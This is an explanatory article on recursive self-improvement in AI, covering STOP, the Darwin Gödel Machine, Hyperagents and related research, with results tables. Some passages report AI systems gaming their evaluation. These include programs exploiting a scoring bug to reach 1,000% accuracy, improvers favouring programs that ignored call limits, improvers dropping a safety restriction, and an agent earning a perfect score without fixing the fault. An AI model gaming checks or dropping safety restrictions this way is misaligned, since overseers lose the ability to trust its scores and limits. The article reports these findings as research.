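# STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve: how far early AI systems improved themselves

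## What would count as recursive self-improvement?

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), a system improves itself and the improved system then makes the next improvement. For decades researchers discussed RSI mainly as a theoretical possibility. They could try it once language models, the trained neural networks behind chatbots, could write working code, because such a model can also write changes to the software that runs it.

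Three systems built between 2023 and 2025 were early attempts at recursive self-improvement. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch et al., 2023) used a language model to rewrite the program that calls the model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) introduced a coding agent (a language model with software that lets it read, write and run code) that edits its own source code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini language models to search for better algorithms, including some for training the Gemini models it runs on.

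### From Good's argument to the Gödel machine

The British statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage in full. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

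The argument needs a premise about how much each generation improves, because a machine might design a better successor and yet gain so little each time that progress dies out. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, credits the philosopher David Chalmers with spelling out the premise that an increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. Yampolskiy writes that an RSI system "gets better at getting better". That rules out a program that buys more memory of a kind it already has, but a program that engineered a faster type of memory could qualify.

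Good described no mechanism. Some early programs did revise parts of themselves. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules in a form that it could edit and test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and weeded out unproductive rules.

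Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program meant to need no such help. It has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the outside world by any ordinary method. The other, the proof searcher, generates candidate rewrites of the whole program and tries to prove that a rewrite is worth making. Its proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for expected future reward that takes computing time into account. The program rewrites itself only after proving a statement of this form:

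u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present program)

If the machine keeps its present program, it also keeps searching, and might find better rewrites later. A proof in favor of a rewrite takes this into account and shows that switching now is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls each such rewrite globally optimal. The rewrite may replace the proof searcher itself, or even the utility function, provided that the new function is provably better as judged by the old one. Schmidhuber also saw no reason why the machine should not spend ten years of a hundred-year life building itself faster hardware, if it could prove that this would be worthwhile.

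Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. One obstacle is Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore pass over some helpful rewrites because it cannot prove that they help. Schmidhuber does not see this as a serious problem, since people could do little with those rewrites either.

The practical obstacles are worse. Trying every proof in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof needed, and the search needs suitable axioms to start from. Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof is showing that it helps to double the speed of a subroutine inside the proof searcher, since the benefit follows from the code and the hardware. Zhang and colleagues give a modern example where no such proof is available. A tool for running tests ought to help a coding agent, but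 its effect depends on the tasks and on how the language model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would settle whether such a tool helps, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead of proving them useful.

### What there is to improve, and how a search improves it

A modern AI agent divides into parts more naturally than Schmidhuber's program. Ren and colleagues write it as a pair, (θ, Σ). The θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Σ stands for the scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that controls its prompts, its tools and what happens to its answers. (Some researchers call this a harness.) A scaffold consists of text and code, so an agent can edit it quickly and undo a bad edit. Changing the weights takes a training run, which is slower and costs more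 but affects everything the model does. Many experiments therefore use a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed throughout.

The weights depend on two more parts, the training process and the hardware. The training process consists of the data, the objective and the optimisation code that produce a model, and improving it helps only when somebody trains the next model. The hardware is the chips on which all of this runs. Better hardware first makes computation faster or cheaper, and it leads to a more capable system only if somebody uses the savings to run more experiments or train a larger model.

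To improve any of these parts, a system needs a way to tell better candidates from worse ones. One way is an evaluator, an automatic test that scores each candidate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that demonstrated self-improvement was stronger where the scoring was more reliable. Formal proof checkers ranked highest, and a model's assessment of its own work ranked lowest. This helps explain why so much of the field works on code and mathematics. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69% of 45 surveyed systems improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or a numerical score.

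The usual way to use an evaluator is evolutionary search over programs. Suppose the aim is a faster program for sorting lists. People write an evaluator that runs each candidate on thousands of lists, rejects any that sorts incorrectly and times the rest. A language model reads an existing program and proposes variants. The evaluator scores them, and the useful ones go into an archive, from which the model draws its next starting points. The archive keeps more than the single best program because a slower variant may contain an idea that leads to a faster program several rounds later. The evaluator needs as much care as the search, because without the check for correct sorting, the winner would be a program that returns the list unchanged.

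Older program search methods often picked candidates at random or listed them one by one. A language model can read a description of the goal, which Zelikman and colleagues suggest may make the search more effective. This is not yet recursive, because the sorting program improves but the system that improves it does not change.

### Four questions to put to a self-improving system

A system may change a scaffold, a set of weights, a training process, a chip design, or an outside program such as a sorting routine. What it changes limits what we can conclude from any success, since a better prompt for one model may not help the next.

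*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats the defining question of RSI as whether the changed part carries out the next change. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent might add a standing instruction to run the tests first, which changes how it does its tasks. It might instead revise the rule that selects its training examples, which changes how later versions learn. Or it might revise the procedure that produces such rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules, and use the new procedure from then on. Only this last change meets their definition of RSI. The standing instruction is harder to classify if the agent also edits its own code, because it would then test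 those edits too.

Whether a system counts as recursively self-improving depends partly on what people keep fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fully self-referential system could in principle modify every part of itself, including the evaluator and the rule for choosing which version to build on, but its main experiments hold both of those fixed. There is a good reason to fix the evaluator, because if a system can revise its own marking scheme, a higher mark may mean only that the marking has become easier. But with every part that is fixed, the system still relies partly on human judgement, much as Lenat's EURISKO relied on its user. People may also choose the goal, set the budget and approve each change before it takes effect.

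Do the gains compound, so that each round's gains make later ones larger or faster? Suppose the first round gains 10 points and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. After n rounds the total is 10(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), for any r other than 1. When r is between 0 and 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − r) but never passes it. With r = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20.

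| r | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 | approaches 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 88 | approaches 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 573 | accelerates |

A system can thus be recursive in structure and still stall. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% better and the second a further 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The table also shows how hard r is to measure in a short experiment. After five rounds, the results for r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 are only 20 points apart, though only the first eventually levels off. The points in the table have no upper limit, but on a test marked out of 100, gains must shrink near the top whatever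 the system is doing.

Yudkowsky frames the dispute over Good's argument with a similar number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The case for a k below 1 in AI is that easy discoveries run out and most search problems require exponentially more computing for each further step. The case for a k slightly above 1 is that the world economy reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially. Those who expect a k well above 1 argue that human inventors could never use their discoveries to make their brains larger or faster, while an AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself.

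In reality the ratio would not stay constant. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a whole, including human researchers. It accounts for improvements becoming harder to find as capability rises, and for a delay before each one speeds up further research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that feedback loops across the field are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

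For a single system, a rising score is weak evidence of compounding, because an unchanged improver will often find more improvements simply by getting more attempts. Researchers can check for this with a fixed-improver control, a comparison run in which the original system makes every change, so improvements never feed into later improving. Pu and colleagues ask for this kind of comparison before anyone credits a gain to a revised way of improving. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a measure that suits such comparisons, which is whether the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a survey that found only limited evidence for improvement that persists and compounds.

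### Strict and loose definitions

Researchers disagree about which of these conditions a system must meet to count as recursive self-improvement. On the strict view, the whole system must be open to improvement, including the model. Zelikman and colleagues apply this standard to STOP, which they say is "not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model does not change.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives an argument for a strict definition. It assumes that any frozen set of weights W has a maximum quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can construct will exceed. Rewriting the scaffold moves the system toward that ceiling, and only a change to the weights or the architecture can raise it. The ceiling is plausible but has not been measured. It also doesn't imply that a system with frozen weights will level off soon, as the paper itself warns.

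On the looser view, any loop that a system applies to itself counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that researchers on software agents now use the term for loops that improve prompts, tools or memory around a frozen model, and it uses the term the same way for its own robotics work. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues call the Darwin Gödel Machine "a practical instantiation of recursive self-improvement", although its model is also frozen. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* discusses both the Darwin Gödel Machine and STOP under the heading of RSI.

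Other surveys from 2026 set strict requirements for something other than the weights. Pu and colleagues require the system to revise its method of making improvements and then reuse the revised method. Chen and colleagues focus on the evaluator. They distinguish "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended RSI, in which the system also changes the criteria or the improvement process. They place nearly all of their 1,250 papers in the bounded category. By their definition, a laboratory that had a model retrain its own weights every week against the same exam would still be doing bounded self-refinement.

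## How did STOP use a language model to improve its own improver?

STOP starts from a short Python program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a score function and returns code that should score higher. Since the improver is also code, it can take its own source as input. The language model is frozen, so only the improver changes from round to round.

Zelikman and colleagues wrote the first version, the seed improver, in about twenty lines. It puts the code to be improved and a description of the score function into a fixed prompt that asks for an improvement that is "novel and non-trivial". It sends this prompt to the model several times in one batch, scores each reply, and returns the best one. It never checks whether the best reply scores higher than the original code, so it can return something worse.

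A score function for a sorting program can simply time the program. An improver's job is to make other programs better, so STOP scores it by the programs it produces. This score is the meta-utility, û:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × the sum of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s) in D

D is a set of |D| downstream tasks, each with a score function u and a starting program s. L is the language model, and I(u, s, L) is the program that improver I returns for a task. If an improver produces programs that score 60%, 70% and 80% on three tasks, its meta-utility is 70%.

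Each round applies the current improver to itself:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

The old improver, I_{t−1}, appears twice because it is both the program that does the rewriting and the code to rewrite.

### One round, step by step

Suppose the only downstream task is to write a fast sorting program, and the seed improver requests five replies.

1. The seed improver puts its own source code into the prompt, along with a description of û. The description explains that the score is an average over tasks but does not reveal the tasks. The model therefore cannot slip a ready-made sorting program into the improver.
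2. The model replies with five rewritten improvers.
3. Each of the five tries to improve the sorting program. It sends its own prompts to the model, collects candidate sorting programs and returns one, which the score function then times.
4. The seed improver returns whichever rewritten improver led to the best sorting program. That improver becomes I₁, and in the next round it rewrites its own code.

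Testing a candidate improver takes many model calls because the improver has to be run in full. The main experiment took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round in each run. Zelikman and colleagues treat these calls as a one-time requirement, because people could use the finished improver on many later tasks.

The meta-utility is also indirect. It measures how well an improver improves sorting programs, and STOP uses it in the hope that such an improver will also be good at improving improvers. Measuring how well it improves improvers seems circular, because the value of a new improver depends partly on the improvers it would write. The paper's appendix avoids this circularity with a biased coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, the program is scored on a downstream task; on tails, it writes its own replacement, and the coin is tossed again for the replacement. The process ends after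 1/λ tosses on average, so the score is well defined. It would take more computation, and the experiments used the simpler û.

### The parity experiment

The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each instance has a hidden subset of positions in a ten-bit string. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9, the string 0100100110 has three ones there, so its label is 1. A program receives 100 labelled strings, a few with the wrong label, and must predict the labels of 20 new ones. Guessing gets half of them right on average.

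A standard method for simultaneous equations would solve the puzzle if none of the labels were wrong, but researchers believe that the wrong labels make it intractable for long strings. Ten bits allow only 1,024 possible subsets, so a good program can still solve it. Zelikman and colleagues chose the puzzle partly because it is little known, so the model was less likely to have been trained on many online solutions.

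With GPT-4, the seed improver produced programs that were about 61% accurate. Average accuracy on 50 held-out instances, across five independent runs, rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Accuracy did not necessarily rise every round in each run, because GPT-4's replies vary and an improver that writes better parity programs may be worse at rewriting itself.

Two simpler methods provide a comparison. A single attempt at improvement, with no scoring, averaged 57.7% among programs that ran without errors and 49.6% with failures included. A greedy method averaged 64.2% by requesting as many replies as the limits allowed, keeping the best, and starting again from it until the budget ran out.

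The greedy score is the more useful benchmark for STOP. The seed improver sends only one batch of prompts, so an improved version can score higher just by sending more. The greedy method, a simple loop written by people, gains about three points that way without any self-improvement.

### Did the improved improver work on other tasks?

Zelikman and colleagues then tested an improver from the fourth round on five new tasks, without changing it further. They picked one of the better improvers, so a typical one might have done less well.

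| Task | Starting program | With the seed improver | With the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (modified) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The largest gain was on 3-SAT, where a program must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. Maxcut requires splitting a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. The improver made little difference to quadratic assignment, which involves placing facilities to minimize the cost of moving things between them.

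The improver behind these gains was quite simple. Its printed code sends three batches of prompts where the seed improver sends one. Each batch uses a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's replies are. The improver stores scores to avoid testing the same program twice and returns the best program it finds. One line recalculates the temperatures, but no later request uses the new values.

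So the improved improver had about three times as many candidates to choose from. Zelikman and colleagues report no greedy baseline for these five tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better search rather than more search. The same doubt applies to later work. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, cites an experiment in which automatic rewriting of scaffolds did not consistently beat simpler ways of using the same amount of computation.

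The paper also includes a mathematical guarantee about new tasks. Suppose the n training tasks are independent random draws from some larger population, and scores run from 0 to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average training score of every improver up to l characters long is within ε of its expected score on new tasks, where

ε = √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

and |Σ| is the number of different characters available. The guarantee is very loose. For improvers of up to 2,000 characters drawn from a set of 128, it takes nearly a million tasks to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. The parity experiment used five copies of one task, so the case for transfer rests on the table.

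### The strategies that GPT-4 wrote

GPT-4 proposed many ways to organise the search. The most common was beam search, which keeps the few best programs so far and tries to improve each of them. GPT-4 also proposed genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate programs over several generations. Many of these genetic algorithms had little chance of working, because they changed random characters or spliced two programs together at arbitrary points. The more sensible versions used the language model to combine and mutate the programs.

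Another strategy was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse program to escape a dead end, but less often as the search goes on. Some improvers split a program into functions and worked on one at a time. These techniques were already standard in computer science, but GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, before researchers published Tree of Thoughts, a well-known scaffold that resembles the beam searches GPT-4 wrote. Some proposals scored too low for STOP to keep.

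The changes seemed to get smaller and less creative in later rounds, often adding features such as caching to an existing idea. There were exceptions. In one ten-round run, the early changes adjusted the temperature and made the search stop when progress stalled, and the improver began to alternate between cautious and adventurous requests only in the seventh round. These impressions come from reading the code, not from measurements, but one would expect changes to shrink if gains did not compound.

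### What happened with weaker models

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with two weaker models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral's Mixtral. With both, average performance fell as the improver rewrote itself. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) gained at least 3%.

With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 started ahead, scoring 65% against GPT-4's 61%. This was mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate programs that ran out of time, such as ones that trained a small neural network for a thousand passes over the data. Success on the first parity programs therefore did not predict success at rewriting the improver.

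GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but wrote crude or faulty code for them. One of its strategies replaced random pieces of text, with a small chance of changing each line. If that chance were 5%, a five-line program would stay unchanged 77% of the time, but a fifty-line improver only 8% of the time. Such a strategy can do little harm to a short parity program and then break the improver in the next round. The indirect score has this weakness because it never measures how an improver performs on code like its own.

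Some GPT-3.5 runs stalled instead, because an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged could score best when most proposed changes were harmful.

STOP's loop thus depends heavily on the language model. The model produces all the new ideas and code, and selection helps only if some of its proposals are good. A weak model can also damage the improver that the next round starts from. Three models are too few to show how capable a model must be for the loop to work, or which abilities matter most.

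### A 1,000% accuracy score

An early version of the parity test contained a scoring error. It calculated accuracy by dividing the number of predictions that matched the true labels by the number of test strings. Zelikman and colleagues had not considered that a program might return its predictions in an array of a different shape. When one did, the calculated accuracy exceeded 1000%.

If a program returns 20 predictions as a column and the 20 labels are stored as a row, the numerical software compares every prediction with every label, making 400 comparisons. About half of them match by chance, and dividing those 200 matches by 20 gives an accuracy of 1,000%. A search for high scores would favor such a program even if its predictions were random. The published version of the test flattens both arrays into lists before comparing them.

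Limits on calls to the model caused a similar problem. When the test did not strictly enforce these limits, programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those. In a separate check, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 dropped a safety restriction in fewer than 1% of the improvers they generated.

### Limits, and what came later

Zelikman and colleagues called the frozen model a fundamental limitation. STOP also needs a score function that runs quickly, which many tasks lack. It keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad round can spoil later rounds, whereas a search with an archive could return to an earlier version. Zelikman and colleagues did not believe STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts write by hand.

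These results are now mainly of historical interest, since current models write far better code than GPT-4 did in 2023. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of STOP with a model from 2025 or 2026.

STOP's experimental design has held up better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examined 20 established works on self-improvement and found that only STOP had compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points. It classes STOP's result as mixed. It also describes a newer comparison of this kind from the MetaRSI project, which gave two copies of one system the same budget for improvement. The original improver raised one copy's score by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the other's by 7.2.

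In a related experiment, *SelfSearch* (2026) tested whether coding agents that edit their own software do better when their improver can change too. Compared with a fixed improver, a changeable one slightly raised the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. In one line of GPT agents, however, the fixed improver did a little better.

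## Did the Darwin Gödel Machine get better at improving itself?

STOP scored its improver by the programs it wrote. The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in May 2025, instead tests the same agent that makes the changes. Editing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that becomes better at fixing software should also become better at editing its own code. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption, and later researchers have tested it.

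### How the loop works

The first agent was a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other could display or overwrite a whole file but not part of one. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
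3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance that the search picks an agent is proportional to this weight:

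w = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(α − α₀))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The midpoint α₀ is 0.5, and λ, which sets how sharply the score matters, is 10. With three agents in the archive, the rule works out as follows:

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 77% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 7% |

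The rule for choosing parents favors agents with high scores and few children. Weak agents still have a small chance of being chosen, and in the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

### What 80 iterations changed

Zhang and colleagues ran the search separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, which often require edits to several files. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in six programming languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. OpenHands, a scaffold written by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model, so the best agent roughly matched good human work of the time.

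The changes were sensible engineering. One made the agent try again, up to three times, if its solution was empty or edited only test files. Others let it view selected lines of a file and replace a specific piece of text. Later versions produced several solutions and used another model call to choose among them.

The finer editing tools could make an agent better at improving itself. The first agent had to reproduce an entire file to change one line of its own code, and any mistake in copying the rest could break the child agent. An agent that can replace a single line avoids that risk.

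### The fixed-improver control

The rise from 20% to 50% could have come simply from making many attempts, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control in which the improver stayed fixed. They also tested versions that used the archive differently.

| Version | Which agent makes the next change | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | none | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | the chosen parent edits itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
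| Fixed improver | always the first agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | the best agent so far edits itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | the latest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With a fixed improver, the agents still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Only the other 11 points, and 10 points on Polyglot, are evidence that better agents made better changes.

The Polyglot gap is weak evidence because the samples are small. The difference is 19 tasks solved instead of 14, and the standard error of such a difference is about 9 percentage points. On SWE-bench, with 200 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, so the gap there is harder to attribute to luck in the tasks.

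The full system's 38.0% on Polyglot was not due to a lucky search, since three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs of the control, or of anything on SWE-bench, so nobody knows how often a fixed improver would do as well.

Choosing the best of many agents also inflates the winner's score, because the winner has usually been lucky on the tasks used to choose it. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50-task subset used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes those 50 tasks. The control's score is inflated in the same way, so part of the inflation cancels out when the two are compared, but not all of it, because the full system had more working agents to choose from.

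On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the full system's children (about 41 agents) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% of the control's (about 26). These percentages are a more direct measure of success at editing agents than benchmark scores are.

Each run of the full system also cost more, at $22,000 compared with about $10,000 for the control, because Zhang and colleagues matched the number of iterations rather than the money spent. For $22,000, the control could have run for roughly 175 iterations. Its gains had tapered off early, so the extra iterations might not have closed the gap, but nobody has tested this.

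The SWE-bench result is moderately good evidence that the agents became better at improving themselves, and the Polyglot result adds little. *SelfSearch*, with newer models, found a much smaller average advantage for an improver that could itself be changed. Neither experiment shows that the gains compounded, because an 11-point lead at the end could arise whether or not each gain made the next one larger.

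### Why the archive mattered

Self-editing did not help much without broad use of the archive. The greedy version, in which the best agent always edits itself, scored almost the same as the fixed improver.

Zhang and colleagues based the greedy version on an earlier system, described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), in which the best agent so far made each new change. Robeyns and colleagues ranked agents by benchmark score, cost and speed, with half the weight on the score. The score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53% over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000.

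The score changed unevenly, reaching 47% in the ninth iteration, falling to 27% in the thirteenth and jumping to 53% in the fourteenth. With only 50 tasks, an agent can rank first partly by luck, and a greedy search will then keep using it. Robeyns and colleagues also don't report a control with a fixed improver among their main results.

The system built by Robeyns and colleagues gained little on mathematics and science questions. The model o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, while the starting agent, which could call on o3-mini, averaged 76%. A scaffold adds little when the model already does well, and it can make results worse. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the agent's added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

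### Did the improvements work elsewhere?

Zhang and colleagues moved the best agents' scaffolds to other models without further changes.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

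The large gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly reflects a poor starting point. With the original tools, this newer model did no better than its predecessor, so the scaffold was probably limiting its performance.

In the Polyglot experiment, o3-mini took the tests while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the changes to the code. Although the search made o3-mini much better at the test, the best scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own Polyglot score by only 1.3 points. The model that did the editing therefore hardly benefited, at least on these exercises, which is another reason to give the Polyglot control less weight when judging self-improvement.

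The scaffolds also transferred between benchmarks. The best agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. The agents are therefore unlikely to have merely memorized answers, which was a concern because o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests when it diagnosed failures. Zhang and colleagues also inspected the changes and found no hard-coded solutions.

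### What people kept fixed

The agents could change their tools, their prompts and the order in which they worked. They could not change:

- the weights of the language models
- the benchmarks and the scoring
- the rules for choosing parents and admitting children to the archive
- the diagnosis step, including o1 and its prompt
- the number of iterations and the limits on running time

The diagnosis prompt included a good deal of human advice, such as keeping tools general and avoiding endless loops. Zhang and colleagues kept the search rules fixed to save money, and suggested that evolving them too could take exponentially more computation. Agents can still exploit scoring rules that they can't change. In a separate case study, one agent earned a perfect score without correcting the underlying fault.

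### Does a high score identify a good improver?

The parent-selection rule assumes that high-scoring agents are good to build on. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

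The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the combined test success rate of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests but its children pass only 15 of 60. Their combined rate is 27 out of 80, or 34%. Agent B passes just 8 of 20, but its children pass 33 of 60, for a combined rate of 51%. If both agents had the same number of children, the Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to build on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to build on B.

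Family rates predicted the success of descendants better, with correlations of 0.778 and 0.626. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant. Part of the advantage probably comes from families having more test results, since a score based on few tests is a poor predictor.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also runs one test at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests run so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of existing agents. After 800 tests it would have about 55 agents.

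With newer models and 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing time was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. A longer run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine with GPT-5 mini raised the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%, and on unseen tasks from a related benchmark from 34.8% to 40.1%.

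The weak correlations undermine the inference that an agent that scores better is also better at improving itself. Family rates do not establish this either, because children inherit their parent's code. An agent may have successful descendants because it edits well or because it gives them a good starting point.

### Making the improver editable

*Hyperagents*, released in March 2026 and revised that November, separates those two explanations. Zhang and colleagues built each agent from two programs in one codebase, one that does the tasks and one that changes the code. The second program replaces the fixed diagnosis step and can rewrite itself. Its first instruction was simply to modify any part of the code. The model, tasks, scoring, number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents stayed fixed.

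This brought no clear benefit in coding. Across five runs, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the gain from the original system. The benefit appeared in other kinds of work. On designing reward functions, which tell a robot in training what counts as success, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.213 for a fixed-improver control. On predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, while the control stayed at 0%. Those zeros are misleading because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and random guesses in that format would have scored much higher.

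The most informative experiment tested the program that makes the changes on a new task. Zhang and colleagues took agents developed on paper review and robotics and used them to develop a program for grading Olympiad mathematics solutions. They froze the program that makes the changes, so it could not improve further, and ran it for 50 iterations.

| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
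|---|---|
| Neither program | 0 points |
| Only the program that does tasks | 10 points |
| Only the program that makes changes | 62 points |
| Both programs | 63 points |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver, so the agents had become better at improving other programs. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the earlier tasks gained nothing in the same test. The successful improvers had learned to record scores across generations and keep notes. In one note, an improver recorded that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and the next version had firmer grounds for rejection.

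Formatting complicates this result too, because the starting grader also scored zero for answering in the wrong form. An improver that had already learned to fix this problem would have a large head start. When Zhang and colleagues let everything change for 200 iterations, the transferred agents reached 64% and agents starting from scratch reached 61%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the earlier experience mainly saved time. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

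### Evaluators that improve too

All these systems depend on a fixed test, which can limit them once it no longer distinguishes better agents from worse ones. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let AI evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

The search runs in stages, each with one fixed evaluator so that scores within the stage are comparable. During the stage, the search also develops alternative evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. At the end of the stage, an alternative replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

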